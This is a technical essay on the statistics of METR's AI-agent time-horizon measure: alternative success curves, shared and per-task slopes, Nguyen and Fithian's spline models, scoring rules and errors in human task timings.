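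Other benchmarks suggest that agents differ in reliability. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports results over eight independent runs per task. The AI systems GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both have a 29% success rate on a single run, but GLM-5.2 succeeds in all eight runs on 16% of the tasks, and Kimi K3 on practically none. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares 22 AI systems over three runs per task. It measures how often a system that solves a task at least once also fails it at least once. This measure also differs between systems with similar average success, and weaker systems tend to be less consistent.

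These results concern consistency on a given task, not the slope. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks is perfectly consistent, but its curve is steep if those are the shortest tasks and flat if they are the database tasks, whatever their length. So the results are a reason to expect differences that a single ability can't express, but they don't show that METR's separate slopes measure those differences.

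A shared slope also has a practical drawback. Each new agent would slightly change the slope, which would change all published horizons. METR's web page of estimates still describes a separate curve for each agent.

### A slope for each task

Test designers normally let the slope vary by question. METR lets it vary by agent instead, a choice that *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calls unusual. METR's tasks, like exam questions, may differ in how sharply they separate strong agents from weak ones. Strong and weak agents might fail a task with an ambiguous instruction about equally often, which would give that task a shallow slope.

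Giving each task its own slope would let the model put less weight on tasks that reveal little about ability, but it wouldn't recover the differences in reliability that a shared slope hides. Each task's slope applies to every agent, so an agent with higher ability still has a better chance of success on every task, and the average success curves still can't cross.

It also makes the horizon harder to calculate, as a METR researcher pointed out in the discussion of the post. Suppose half of the tasks have a slope of 0.4 and the other half 1.6. On tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds 64% of the time on the first half and 90% on the second, or 77% on average. If every task had the average slope of 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time. The simple formula for the 80% horizon, $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, therefore no longer works, and the calculation has to average over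 the tasks' slopes.

In Nguyen and Fithian's data, each task's slope would have to be estimated from the results of at most 26 AI systems. A task that all of them solve, or that none of them solves, provides almost no information about its slope. Barry lists per-task slopes among the reasonable changes to METR's model, but he didn't fit them because they would have required a different model structure.

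## Claude Opus 4.6 under eleven alternative success curves

The shared slope is one of eleven alternatives to METR's success curve that Alexander Barry tried in METR's research note. The others change the curve's shape or how it is fitted. Barry refitted 20 AI systems but focused on Claude Opus 4.6 because its horizon was closest to the end of the task suite. The choice of curve generally matters less for other systems.

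### How failures on easy tasks move a 12-hour horizon

The logistic curve has thin tails, so its predicted failure rate falls quickly towards zero as tasks get shorter. Real agents, however, occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. Each such failure lowers the log-likelihood by $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted success probability. For tasks of length $t$ far below the horizon $h$, this is roughly $\beta(\log h-\log t)$. For Opus 4.6, a failure on a three-second task lowers the log-likelihood by 5.7 at the fitted slope of 0.6, and would lower it by 9.6 at a slope of 1. A success on the same task lowers it by less than 0.01 at either slope. A few failures can therefore outweigh many successes, and they flatten the whole fitted curve.

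To measure the effect, Barry set all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to success, left the results on longer tasks unchanged and refitted the logistic curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

So an agent with strictly better results got a shorter 50% horizon. The two new horizons imply that the slope rose from 0.6 to slightly below 1. The new curve is higher than the old one for tasks of up to five or six hours and lower for longer tasks. Its predicted success rate on 30-hour tasks is about 24%, compared with 37% before, although Barry hadn't changed any result on a long task. Among the systems he tested, only Opus 4.6 lost much of its 50% horizon in this way.

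The failures responsible are probably on the HCAST tasks between one and 15 minutes, because leaving out the SWAA tasks, which are the shortest, hardly changes the horizons. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that success rates drop abruptly between the SWAA tasks and the HCAST tasks, and a smooth curve with two parameters can't follow a drop like that.

### Ceilings, floors and thick tails

The simplest remedy is a ceiling on the predicted success rate. Barry multiplied the logistic curve by 0.995:

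$$p = 0.995\;\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

Even the easiest task now has a predicted failure rate of at least one in 200, so a single failure can't lower the log-likelihood by more than 5.3. Barry based that rate on research into human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, but he says he didn't consider the exact value carefully. He also fitted a version that combines the ceiling with correlated runs.

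Capping the success probability at 99.5% changes little for Opus 4.6. Going by figures in METR's note, the 50% horizon falls to about 11 hours 10 minutes and the 80% horizon rises to about 1 hour 17 minutes. The ordinary logistic curve already predicts that Opus 4.6 fails 4% of four-minute tasks, so allowing for a 0.5% failure rate matters only for tasks of a few seconds. If most of the troublesome failures are on tasks of several minutes, a 99.5% ceiling is too high to account for them.

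A guessing floor sets a minimum success rate, as a ceiling sets a maximum. Kwa and colleagues claim that leaving out the floor matters only for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the SWAA success rates in their data support this. GPT-2 succeeded on 40% of the tasks and GPT-3 on 65%. If every task were multiple-choice with four options, those rates would correspond to knowing the answer to only 20% and 53% of them. The same correction would lower GPT-3.5's 95% by less than two points. The true corrections are smaller, because two of the five SWAA families require a typed answer.

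A third option is a curve with thicker tails. The Cauchy curve replaces $\sigma$ with

$$f(x)=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan(x), \qquad x=\beta(\log h-\log t)$$

The Cauchy and logistic curves nearly agree at 80% success when they have the same horizon and slope, but they differ far below the horizon. There, the Cauchy curve's predicted failure rate is about $1/(\pi x)$, while the logistic curve's is about $e^{-x}$. With the horizon and slope from Opus 4.6's logistic fit, the Cauchy curve predicts failure on 10% of four-minute tasks and 5.5% of three-second tasks, compared with 4% and 0.3% for the logistic curve.

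The Cauchy curve allows for surprising failures, but its predicted failure rate on three-second tasks looks too high. In Kwa and colleagues' data, every system from GPT-4 onwards with SWAA results succeeded on at least 97% of those tasks, and Opus 4.6 is much stronger than GPT-4. A steeper Cauchy curve would lower the predicted rate only slowly, because halving the failure rate in the tail requires doubling the slope.

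### Success as survival

Another of Barry's curves comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live or machines run before they fail. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest survival model for METR's data. For every minute that a person would need for the task, the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake. Its success rate is then

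$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon $h$ is the agent's half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, because doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Solving for the task length gives

$$t_p = h\,\log_2\frac1p$$

so the 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

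In Ord's explanation, a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. However finely we divide the task, the success rate is the same, so a 60-minute task is as likely to succeed as six 10-minute tasks in a row. The model also implies that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes, since a mistake they could repair wouldn't make the task fail.

Ord's half-life model needs one parameter per agent, and METR's needs two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which compares the same two kinds of curve for mathematical problems, describes the extra parameter as the drawback of not assuming exponential decay. On a log time scale, all of Ord's curves have the same shape, so his model is a one-parameter item response model with a different link function and a slope fixed in advance.

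Ord drew exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He didn't test the fit formally. His best example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon of 15 minutes was a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes, not far from the third that an exponential curve predicts.

Agents with a given 50% horizon fail short tasks more often than the half-life model predicts. The model puts the 80% horizon at a third of the 50% horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length in the original data, which makes the ratio a fifth, and for Opus 4.6 the ratio is a tenth.

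The Weibull curve has a second number to accommodate this:

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

With $k=1$, the curve is Ord's model. If $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in the first minute. At $k=0.6$, the failure rate drops by about a quarter each time the working time doubles.

Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found $k$ below 1 for every AI system, with most values near 0.6. The value was about 0.37 for the people who attempted the tasks. Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because the results were consistent across systems. Barry's Weibull fit for Opus 4.6 implies a $k$ of about 0.5.

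The data give much weaker grounds for choosing between the Weibull and the logistic curve. Ord reports that the logistic fits slightly better in Hamilton's analysis, but he still slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori. The choice matters most at high success rates. Ord says that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one, but the gap depends heavily on how closely the two fits agree at other success rates. For Opus 4.6, where they give similar 50% and 80% horizons, the 99% horizon is about 8 seconds with the Weibull and 20 seconds with the logistic. Ord's conclusion that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain holds whether the gap is this size or the one he reports.

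A Weibull fit with $k$ below 1 also doesn't show that an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of the tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. On one-hour tasks it succeeds 84% of the time on the first kind and 6% on the second, or 45% on average. On four-hour tasks the average is 25%, whereas a constant failure rate that gives 45% at one hour would give 4%. The combined curve therefore seems to show a falling failure rate, even though the rate is constant on every task, because nearly all of the successes at four hours are on the easier kind.

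Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates. Such a curve could also come from tasks with rising failure rates. If each task follows a Weibull curve and tasks differ only in the overall level of their failure rates, a fitted slope of $\beta$ shows only that the within-task $k$ is at least $\beta$. Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays the same or rises.

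Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a comparable two-hour task, because either way the agent must work for two hours without failing. If the rate falls during a task, the single long run is more likely to succeed. Zhao made this comparison with METR's public data and found no clear case of a falling rate. For the five strongest agents on the 2025 suite, the results suggest a rising rate. On Time Horizon 1.1, however, that finding disappears when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times.

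Even the stronger result assumes that a one-hour task can be treated as the first hour of a longer one, an assumption that can't be tested with METR's data. Difficulty might grow faster than the time a task takes humans. METR's own estimates don't rely on this assumption, since a 50% horizon depends only on the average success rate at each task length, whatever causes the failures.

### Least squares and curves without a formula

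Barry also kept the logistic curve but changed the criterion for a good fit. Instead of maximising the likelihood, he minimised the weighted sum of squared errors, $\sum_t w_t(S_t-p_t)^2$. A completely wrong prediction now costs at most 1 per task. Minimising this sum means following the direction

$$2\sum_t w_t\,(S_t-p_t)\;p_t(1-p_t)\;(\log h-\log t)$$

when adjusting the slope. This is the likelihood formula with an extra factor, $2p_t(1-p_t)$, which is close to zero wherever the curve is confident.

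For Opus 4.6, a failure on a three-second task affects the slope almost five times as much as a failure on a one-hour task under maximum likelihood, but only a tenth as much under least squares. But least squares hardly distinguishes a failure rate of one in 100 from one in 10,000, so it is a poor basis for estimating horizons at very high success rates. Barry also fitted the Cauchy curve by least squares.

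His last four alternatives have no fixed formula and follow the observed success rates more directly:

- LOESS fits a separate line at each task length, using the nearest half of the data and giving the closest tasks the most weight.
- The monotone spline joins polynomial pieces at 15 points into a smooth curve that can only fall.
- Isotonic regression also finds the closest fit that never rises. Where an agent does better on longer tasks than on shorter ones, the standard procedure averages the two groups.
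- The rolling average takes the mean success rate of all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

With these methods, a failure on a three-second task can't change the curve at 12 hours through a shared slope. But they have to estimate the 50% point from nearby tasks, and there are few of these for Opus 4.6. LOESS and the rolling average can also rise with task length, so they might cross 50% more than once. The horizon would then not be well defined, which is why Nguyen and Fithian assume a strictly falling curve. When Barry added random errors to the human times, some LOESS curves for Opus 4.6 never reached 50%.

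### How far the estimates move

Across the methods that Barry considers reasonable, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varies by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. METR's current figures are near the top of the 50% range and the bottom of the 80% range. For recent systems, the alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% (from 12 hours to a little under 8, for example) and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

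METR's note doesn't list all of the horizons as numbers, but those for three of the alternatives can be calculated from other figures in it. The two horizons then determine the curve and the predicted success rates in the last three columns. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours.

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 4 minutes | 30 hours | 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
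| Logistic, own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 96% | 37% | 17% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 0.995 | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 17 min | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 95% | 32% | 7% |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 98% | 25% | 7% |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon depends more on how steep the curve is than on which S-shape it follows, at least within the range of METR's tasks. Switching from the logistic to the Weibull curve, which has a very different formula, moves the horizon by less than an hour. Keeping the logistic formula but using the shared slope lowers it by more than three and a half hours.

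All of these changes are smaller than the uncertainty about which tasks METR happened to include. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, and Barry found that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside them. This is only partly reassuring, because the intervals describe scatter around an estimate, while most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon of the strongest agents.

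Barry compared the curves on held-out task families. The shared slope predicted best, followed by a group with similar errors: LOESS, the Weibull curve, and the original, corrected and ceiling versions of the logistic curve. He doesn't include the Cauchy curves, the monotone spline, isotonic regression or the rolling average in that group. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the spline did badly because Barry fitted one to each agent separately.

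That group includes both the original and the corrected logistic fit, which shows that the comparison can't detect much. The two fits differ only in the penalty on the slope, and removing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. If held-out errors barely change when horizons shift that much, they can't settle whether Opus 4.6's horizon is 11 hours or 12. The scores average over all agents and task lengths, and only a small part of the data comes from strong agents on tasks of many hours, so the scores are better evidence about the general shape of the curve than about one agent's horizon.

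### No tasks longer than 30 hours

The four curves in the table are within 12 percentage points of each other at 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks. At 167 hours, the logistic curve with its own slope predicts more than twice the success rate that the Weibull curve does, and there are no results that could show which is more accurate.

The missing tasks also affect the estimates within the suite. For a logistic curve, the information that one run provides about the slope, with the horizon held fixed, is

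$$I(\beta)=p\,(1-p)\,(\log h-\log t)^2$$

A task as long as the horizon provides no information about the slope, because the curve passes through 50% there whatever its slope. Tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon are useful, provided their outcome isn't nearly certain. For Opus 4.6, a four-minute task provides more than five times as much information about the slope as a 30-hour task. A 167-hour task would provide about five times as much as the 30-hour one.

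The suite has no such tasks, so the slope for Opus 4.6 comes almost entirely from tasks shorter than its horizon. This is why changing results on tasks under 15 minutes could lower the 50% horizon by three hours.

Adding longer tasks would be the direct solution, though Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to go beyond 30 hours. They also see no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising with the logarithm of human time, as it roughly does now. Success might fall faster or more slowly among week-long tasks than among day-long ones. None of the eleven alternative curves has data from that range, so their agreement on shorter tasks is not evidence about longer ones.

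## Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises with length

In METR's fit, every doubling of the time a task takes humans lowers an agent's log-odds of success by the same amount, whether from two seconds to four or from ten hours to twenty. The shared slope, the ceiling and the Weibull curve change how steeply success falls, or in what shape, but they also treat all doublings as equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by refitting the results of 26 agents on 228 tasks with models that let some doublings count for more than others. The steps were nearly equal over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI agents than shorter ones.

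### A shared curve from human time to difficulty

Their Model 1 changes one term of the shared-slope fit:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ sets the ability of agent $j$, $\beta$ is the shared slope, and $f$ converts log human time into difficulty. If $f$ is a straight line, the model reduces to the shared-slope fit, which Nguyen and Fithian use as their baseline.

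They make $f$ a spline with four joining points inside the range. They build it from rising pieces with nonnegative weights, so difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. They also set $f$ equal to log human time for the shortest and longest tasks. Without that condition, stretching $f$ and shrinking $\beta$ to match would leave every prediction unchanged.

In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) said that a falling spline would be better than the logistic curve, mainly for success levels other than 50%. It said it had not used one because it wanted a method that people could easily understand, it had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters, and reproducing its results already takes about 300,000 logistic fits. Alexander Barry later tried splines for METR, fitting a separate one for each agent, and they did worse than the shared-slope fit.

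Sharing the curve across agents reduces the number of parameters. Model 1 needs 26 abilities and a handful of numbers for the slope and the shape, about 30 in total, compared with 52 for METR's fit. But sharing doesn't make up for the shortage of tasks. The agents attempted largely the same tasks, so an unusually hard batch of five-minute tasks would bend $f$ however many agents were in the data.

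Model 1 still gives all tasks of the same length the same difficulty. Model 2 lets them scatter:

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

The difficulty $\theta_i$ of task $i$ is the average difficulty of tasks of its length, plus a deviation $\xi$ shared by its task family and a deviation $\varepsilon$ specific to the task. Both deviations average zero, and their typical size can vary with task length. Model 2 also allows for dependence between repeated runs, and its horizons are calculated by averaging success over the scatter in difficulty.

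### Ten times longer, hardly any harder

The fitted $f$ rises in a nearly straight line from one second to two minutes and from 30 minutes to 30 hours, but is nearly flat in between. On a chart of time horizons, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that the first is a much smaller improvement than the second.

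To see how much smaller it could be, suppose $f$ is only a seventh as steep between 3 and 30 minutes as it is from 30 minutes to 5 hours, where the slope is the 0.84 implied by METR's shared-slope figures. Three agents with horizons of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours would then succeed at these rates:

| 50% horizon | 3-minute tasks | 30-minute tasks | 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 43% | 10% |
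| 30 minutes | 57% | 50% | 13% |
| 5 hours | 90% | 87% | 50% |

The agent with the 30-minute horizon does at most seven percentage points better than the one with the 3-minute horizon. The agent with the 5-hour horizon does 33 to 37 points better than the one with the 30-minute horizon.

A flat stretch also makes horizons inside it hard to pin down. In Model 1, a small change in ability changes the log horizon by

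$$\Delta\log_2 h \approx \frac{\Delta\alpha}{\beta f'(\log_2 h)}$$

where $f'$ is the steepness of $f$ at the horizon. Where $f$ is a seventh as steep, the same error in ability causes an error in log horizon seven times larger. An error that would change a 5-hour horizon by a factor of 1.3 could change a 5-minute horizon by a factor of about six. A horizon in this range can therefore be the best available estimate and still say little about the agent.

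The baseline fits a straight line, so it can't capture the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian show this for six agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by plotting observed success rates for groups of tasks of similar length. Models 1 and 2 follow these rates more closely than the baseline does. They also change the agents' 50% horizons substantially, in some cases to values outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. However, Model 2's ability estimates follow METR's published horizons almost exactly once both are on the same scale.

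When the fitted line is wrong between 2 and 30 minutes, the point where it crosses 50% depends on the mix of shorter and longer tasks around it. METR ran three agents on its 2025 suite and its newer one with the same evaluation software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9 minutes to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 56 minutes, and o3's rose from 94 minutes to 116. The misfit would make GPT-4o's horizon sensitive to a change of tasks, but chance explains the drop equally well because the two confidence intervals, 4 to 18 minutes and 3 to 12 minutes, overlap so much.

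### Scoring the horizon itself

Nguyen and Fithian compared the models on held-out task families, using the same five groups as in their test of the shared slope.

Two of their scores are cross-entropy, which they call the marginal log score, and squared error, or the Brier score. Both judge the predicted probabilities at every task length. A model could do well on them and still put the 50% horizon in the wrong place, so Nguyen and Fithian added a score that depends on the horizon alone. For a success level $q$ and the corresponding horizon $h_q$, each run costs

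$$
\begin{cases}
q & \text{if the agent fails a task shorter than } h_q\\
1-q & \text{if the agent completes a task longer than } h_q\\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

For the 80% horizon, failing a task inside the horizon carries a penalty of 0.8, and completing one outside it carries a penalty of 0.2. For a success threshold $q$, the penalties are $q$ and $1-q$. If an agent completes a share $p$ of the tasks of some length, the average penalty per run is $q(1-p)$ when the horizon includes that length and $(1-q)p$ when it doesn't. Including the length gives a lower penalty exactly when $p$ is greater than $q$. The penalty is therefore lowest when the horizon is set at the point where the success rate falls below $q$, which is how Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon.

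Statisticians call this the elementary score because other scores can be built from it. For example, the Brier score is twice its sum over all levels of $q$. The elementary score is noisy at any one level because only tasks that fall between two competing horizons can distinguish them. Nguyen and Fithian therefore averaged it over levels from 45% to 55% and from 75% to 85%.

They calculated four scores, including two elementary ones, the log score and the Brier score, under three weightings each. The weighting determines whether a score describes a randomly chosen task, a randomly chosen family or something in between. If all tasks count equally, a family of 16 tasks has 16 times the weight of a family with one task. If all families count equally, the two have the same weight. METR's compromise, which weights each family by the square root of its size, gives the larger family four times the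 weight.

Models 1 and 2 both had better point estimates than the baseline on all 12 measures. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the elementary score for every success level, weighting all families equally. In that plot, the two models' advantage appears mainly at levels above 40%, so the comparison supports the new 50% and 80% horizons better than it would support a 20% horizon.

Much of the improvement comes from the six agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual agents, the confidence interval for the improvement includes zero. The results are good evidence that difficulty doesn't rise linearly with log human time, but they don't show that GPT-4o's new horizon is more accurate than its old one. For the strongest agents, all three models give nearly the same curves, so the flat stretch has little effect on horizons of many hours.

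The comparison also leaves out METR's own fit, which beat the baseline on one measure, the elementary score near 50% with all tasks weighted equally. Beating the baseline on that measure therefore doesn't show that Models 1 and 2 would beat METR's fit.

### Predictiveness and comparability

Even a perfectly estimated horizon is useful only if human time is informative about difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests of this. The first, predictiveness, is whether human time predicts which tasks an agent will complete. The second, comparability, is whether the same ratio between two horizons means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

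Suppose agent B has a much longer horizon than agent A. To check predictiveness, they compare the two agents' success rates at A's horizon and again at B's:

$$p_B(h_A)-p_A(h_A) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_B(h_B)-p_A(h_B)$$

If both differences are small, B's longer horizon doesn't reflect a large gain in capability. In the table above, both differences are 7 points between the agents with horizons of 3 and 30 minutes, and 37 points between the agents with horizons of 30 minutes and 5 hours. Predictiveness is therefore poor between 3 and 30 minutes. Comparability also fails, because the two tenfold increases in horizon correspond to very different gains in capability.

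One of their diagnostic plots shows each task's human time against its estimated difficulty, with $f$ drawn through the points. They compare the steepness of $f$ with that of a reference line that rises 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log human time. At that slope, human time would explain exactly half of the variation in difficulty. Across METR's whole suite, $f$ is about as steep as the line, so human time predicts difficulty well overall. Between 2 and 30 minutes, $f$ is much flatter but difficulty still varies, so some other property of the tasks must make some harder than others.

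The other plot shows agents' predicted success rates by release date, on a log-odds scale, with one curve for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Each length is about four times the one before, so the baseline spaces the curves almost equally regardless of the data. In Model 2, the curves for 4 and 15 minutes are close together. An agent whose horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes gains much less at every task length than an agent that makes a similar jump elsewhere.

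Nguyen and Fithian assume in these tests that METR's tasks represent real work, that one ability and one difficulty are enough, and that the human times are accurate and mean the same thing for every task. Critics of the time horizon have mostly disputed these assumptions. A suite could pass both tests and still consist of tasks that nobody needs done. The tests are most useful for rejecting a measure, and Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had found human time a poor guide to AI success on video-understanding tasks.

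### Where the flat stretch might come from

The flat stretch begins just after METR's tasks change from SWAA to HCAST. Agents answer the single-step SWAA tasks from a simple prompt, whereas HCAST tasks, which start at one minute, require them to run commands on a computer and read the results.

In Kwa and colleagues' data, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 completed 95% of the SWAA tasks and 1% of the HCAST tasks. An early version of GPT-4 completed 98% and 23%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 100% and 58%. Part of the drop is due to length, since some HCAST tasks take many hours, but length alone can hardly explain a fall from 95% to 1%.

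An agent that can't reliably operate a computer will fail short HCAST tasks almost as often as somewhat longer ones. Kwa and colleagues found that a GPT-4 agent had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of the 31 failed runs they examined. This caused only 2 of 32 failures by OpenAI's later o1. If even short tasks require basic computer skills, difficulty would rise steeply at the start of HCAST and then, over a range of longer tasks, increase little with length.

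If this explanation is right, the flat stretch is partly due to GPT-4-era agents and not only to the tasks. Model 1 can't represent this, because all agents share one $f$. Data from newer agents would be the natural test, but they complete most tasks in this range, and their few failures provide little evidence about which tasks are harder.

Overhead in the human times may also explain why $f$ is flat here. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead flattens $f$ only if it varies between tasks. Two 10-minute tasks might contain two and a half and seven and a half minutes of work, and human time would then be a poor guide to which is harder. If the overhead were the same for every task, it would make $f$ steeper. With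 three minutes of overhead, a 4-minute task contains one minute of work and a 12-minute task contains nine, so the work grows ninefold while human time triples.

A third possibility is that METR's 5-minute tasks happen to be harder for agents than its 20-minute ones. Because $f$ is required never to fall, the best fit would then be flat over that range. Cross-validation makes it unlikely that one odd family is responsible, because the models also predicted better on families left out of the fit, but it can't rule out a peculiarity that many HCAST families share.

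### Claude 3.7 Sonnet between one and four hours

In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* described a much sharper irregularity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of METR's tasks of one to two hours but failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which pulled its fitted 50% horizon down to 59 minutes. The post's main criticism was that METR had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the horizons of 2025's leading agents fell.

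The post's author later suggested a simpler rule, in which the horizon is the task length where an agent's success rate first drops below 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would be two hours. The elementary score gives the same answer on these data. On tasks of one to two hours, the penalty per run is 0.30 for a one-hour horizon and 0.20 for a two-hour horizon. But this answer depends on eight tasks, and one fewer success among them would lower the rate to about 48% and the horizon to one hour. METR's curve fits those eight tasks less closely but is more stable, because it also uses results from much shorter and longer tasks.

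A commenter on the post tried local linear regression, the method behind LOESS, as a compromise. The commenter took the horizon to be the median of all task lengths at which the data couldn't rule out a 50% success rate. The confidence intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, as expected from a method that ignores distant tasks, but the growth in horizons over time looked much the same. A METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and also found exponential growth, with very large error bars where the line fitted badly.

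These replies support the long-run trend but not the 59-minute figure. Anyone comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a rival released the same month would still need to know whether its horizon was one hour or two.

The post also argued that the horizon may add little to plain accuracy. Its author fixed the slope at 0.7 for every agent and recovered the trend from the agents' average success rates and the list of task lengths, without looking at which tasks each agent had completed. With a fixed slope, the best-fitting horizon is the one at which the weighted totals of predicted and observed successes match, so it depends only on the observed total. In the shared-slope fit and in Model 1, once the common curve is fixed, six failures on three-hour tasks lower an agent's horizon exactly as much as six equally weighted failures on ten-minute tasks. Only a fit with a separate slope for each agent,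 such as METR's, takes account of which tasks the agent failed.

Another objection in the post was that human time seems to predict success well only because the SWAA tasks are so easy. A commenter had an AI system repeat the analysis without them. Average success still fell by about 7.6 percentage points per doubling of human time, compared with 7.2 when they were included, but the share of variation explained dropped from 83% to 51%. A METR researcher replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers that share, and that human time would explain none of the variation among tasks that all took 47 minutes. This reply is sound for the suite as a whole, but an average slope from one minute to many hours can hide a flat stretch. The commenter also fitted an S-shaped curve with a free upper limit to the same tasks, and it levelled off at about 70% success for the shortest ones. The commenter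 thought the result looked terrible, but a flat stretch among the shorter HCAST tasks would produce the same pattern.

Chance can explain much of the gap between two and four hours. METR's curve predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completes about 26% of tasks in the middle of that range. At that rate, if the model either always or never completes a given task, it would fail all six tasks in the range about 17% of the time. A true success rate of 39% would still produce six failures one time in 20. These calculations treat the six tasks as unrelated, but the model is more likely to fail all of them if they are similar.

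The type of task may matter too. Most of the six tasks were cybersecurity contests, and the post's author suspected that Anthropic had avoided training its systems on such tasks because the skills are dangerous. The post offers no direct evidence of this, but a weakness in cybersecurity would explain the failures regardless of the tasks' length. It would also explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed some tasks of more than four hours.

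The remaining possibility is that success dips between two and four hours and then recovers, for tasks of all kinds. Neither METR's curve nor Model 1 could show a recovery, because both only allow success to fall with length. But a dip common to many agents would appear in Model 1 as a second flat stretch, and Nguyen and Fithian found $f$ close to linear there. That makes a general dip unlikely, though it is weak evidence about any single agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on cybersecurity tasks shorter than two hours would be more informative. If it also failed those unusually often, the type of task would be a better explanation than the length.

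## Errors in the human times

Nguyen and Fithian's spline lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time, but it takes each task's human time as given, just as METR's fit does. Those times come from a few attempts or from an expert's judgement. They contain both random and systematic errors, which affect the horizons differently.

### From attempts to a human time

METR's contractors work in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Nguyen and Fithian say that each task typically gets about four attempts, many of which fail. For the 2025 suite, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 of roughly 460 attempts on HCAST tasks and dropped the rest because the person had failed or broken the rules.

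Leaving out failed attempts makes human times too short. Suppose four people would need 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours for a task, but METR pays for at most eight hours. Three succeed, and the geometric mean of their times is four hours. If the fourth had finished, the mean would have been 5.7 hours. The bias is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

Kwa and colleagues dropped the failures anyway, partly because working out how success depends on time spent would take many more attempts per task. They also thought that many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to AI agents, such as boredom or a lack of expertise in the field. The pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so that they could move on to a task where they expected to earn more. When Kwa and colleagues fitted a success curve to the contractors, the 50% horizon was only about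 an hour and a half, though people could spend up to eight hours on a task.

Other ways of calculating the human times would make them longer. METR's January note on the limits of the measure mentions survival analysis, which would count a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. The ordinary average of the successful times would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean. In its later study of other domains, METR adjusted task lengths for human failure rates where it knew them.

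The share of tasks whose human time is an expert estimate rose from 12% (21 of 169) in the data of Kwa and colleagues to 29% in Time Horizon 1.1. Experts base these estimates partly on trial runs that didn't follow the timing rules and on the lengths of similar tasks. METR's five human timings for tasks of eight hours or more may well come from RE-Bench, where eight hours was the time limit. If so, METR hasn't measured any human time above eight hours.

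### Whose time it is

Human time also depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues took issues from one of METR's code repositories and compared the staff who maintain it with outside contractors. Contractors took 69, 81 and 93 minutes on three issues that each took the maintainers five minutes. A 20-minute issue took a contractor 113 minutes, and the solution still needed changes before METR could use it. The comparison covers only four issues, on which the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

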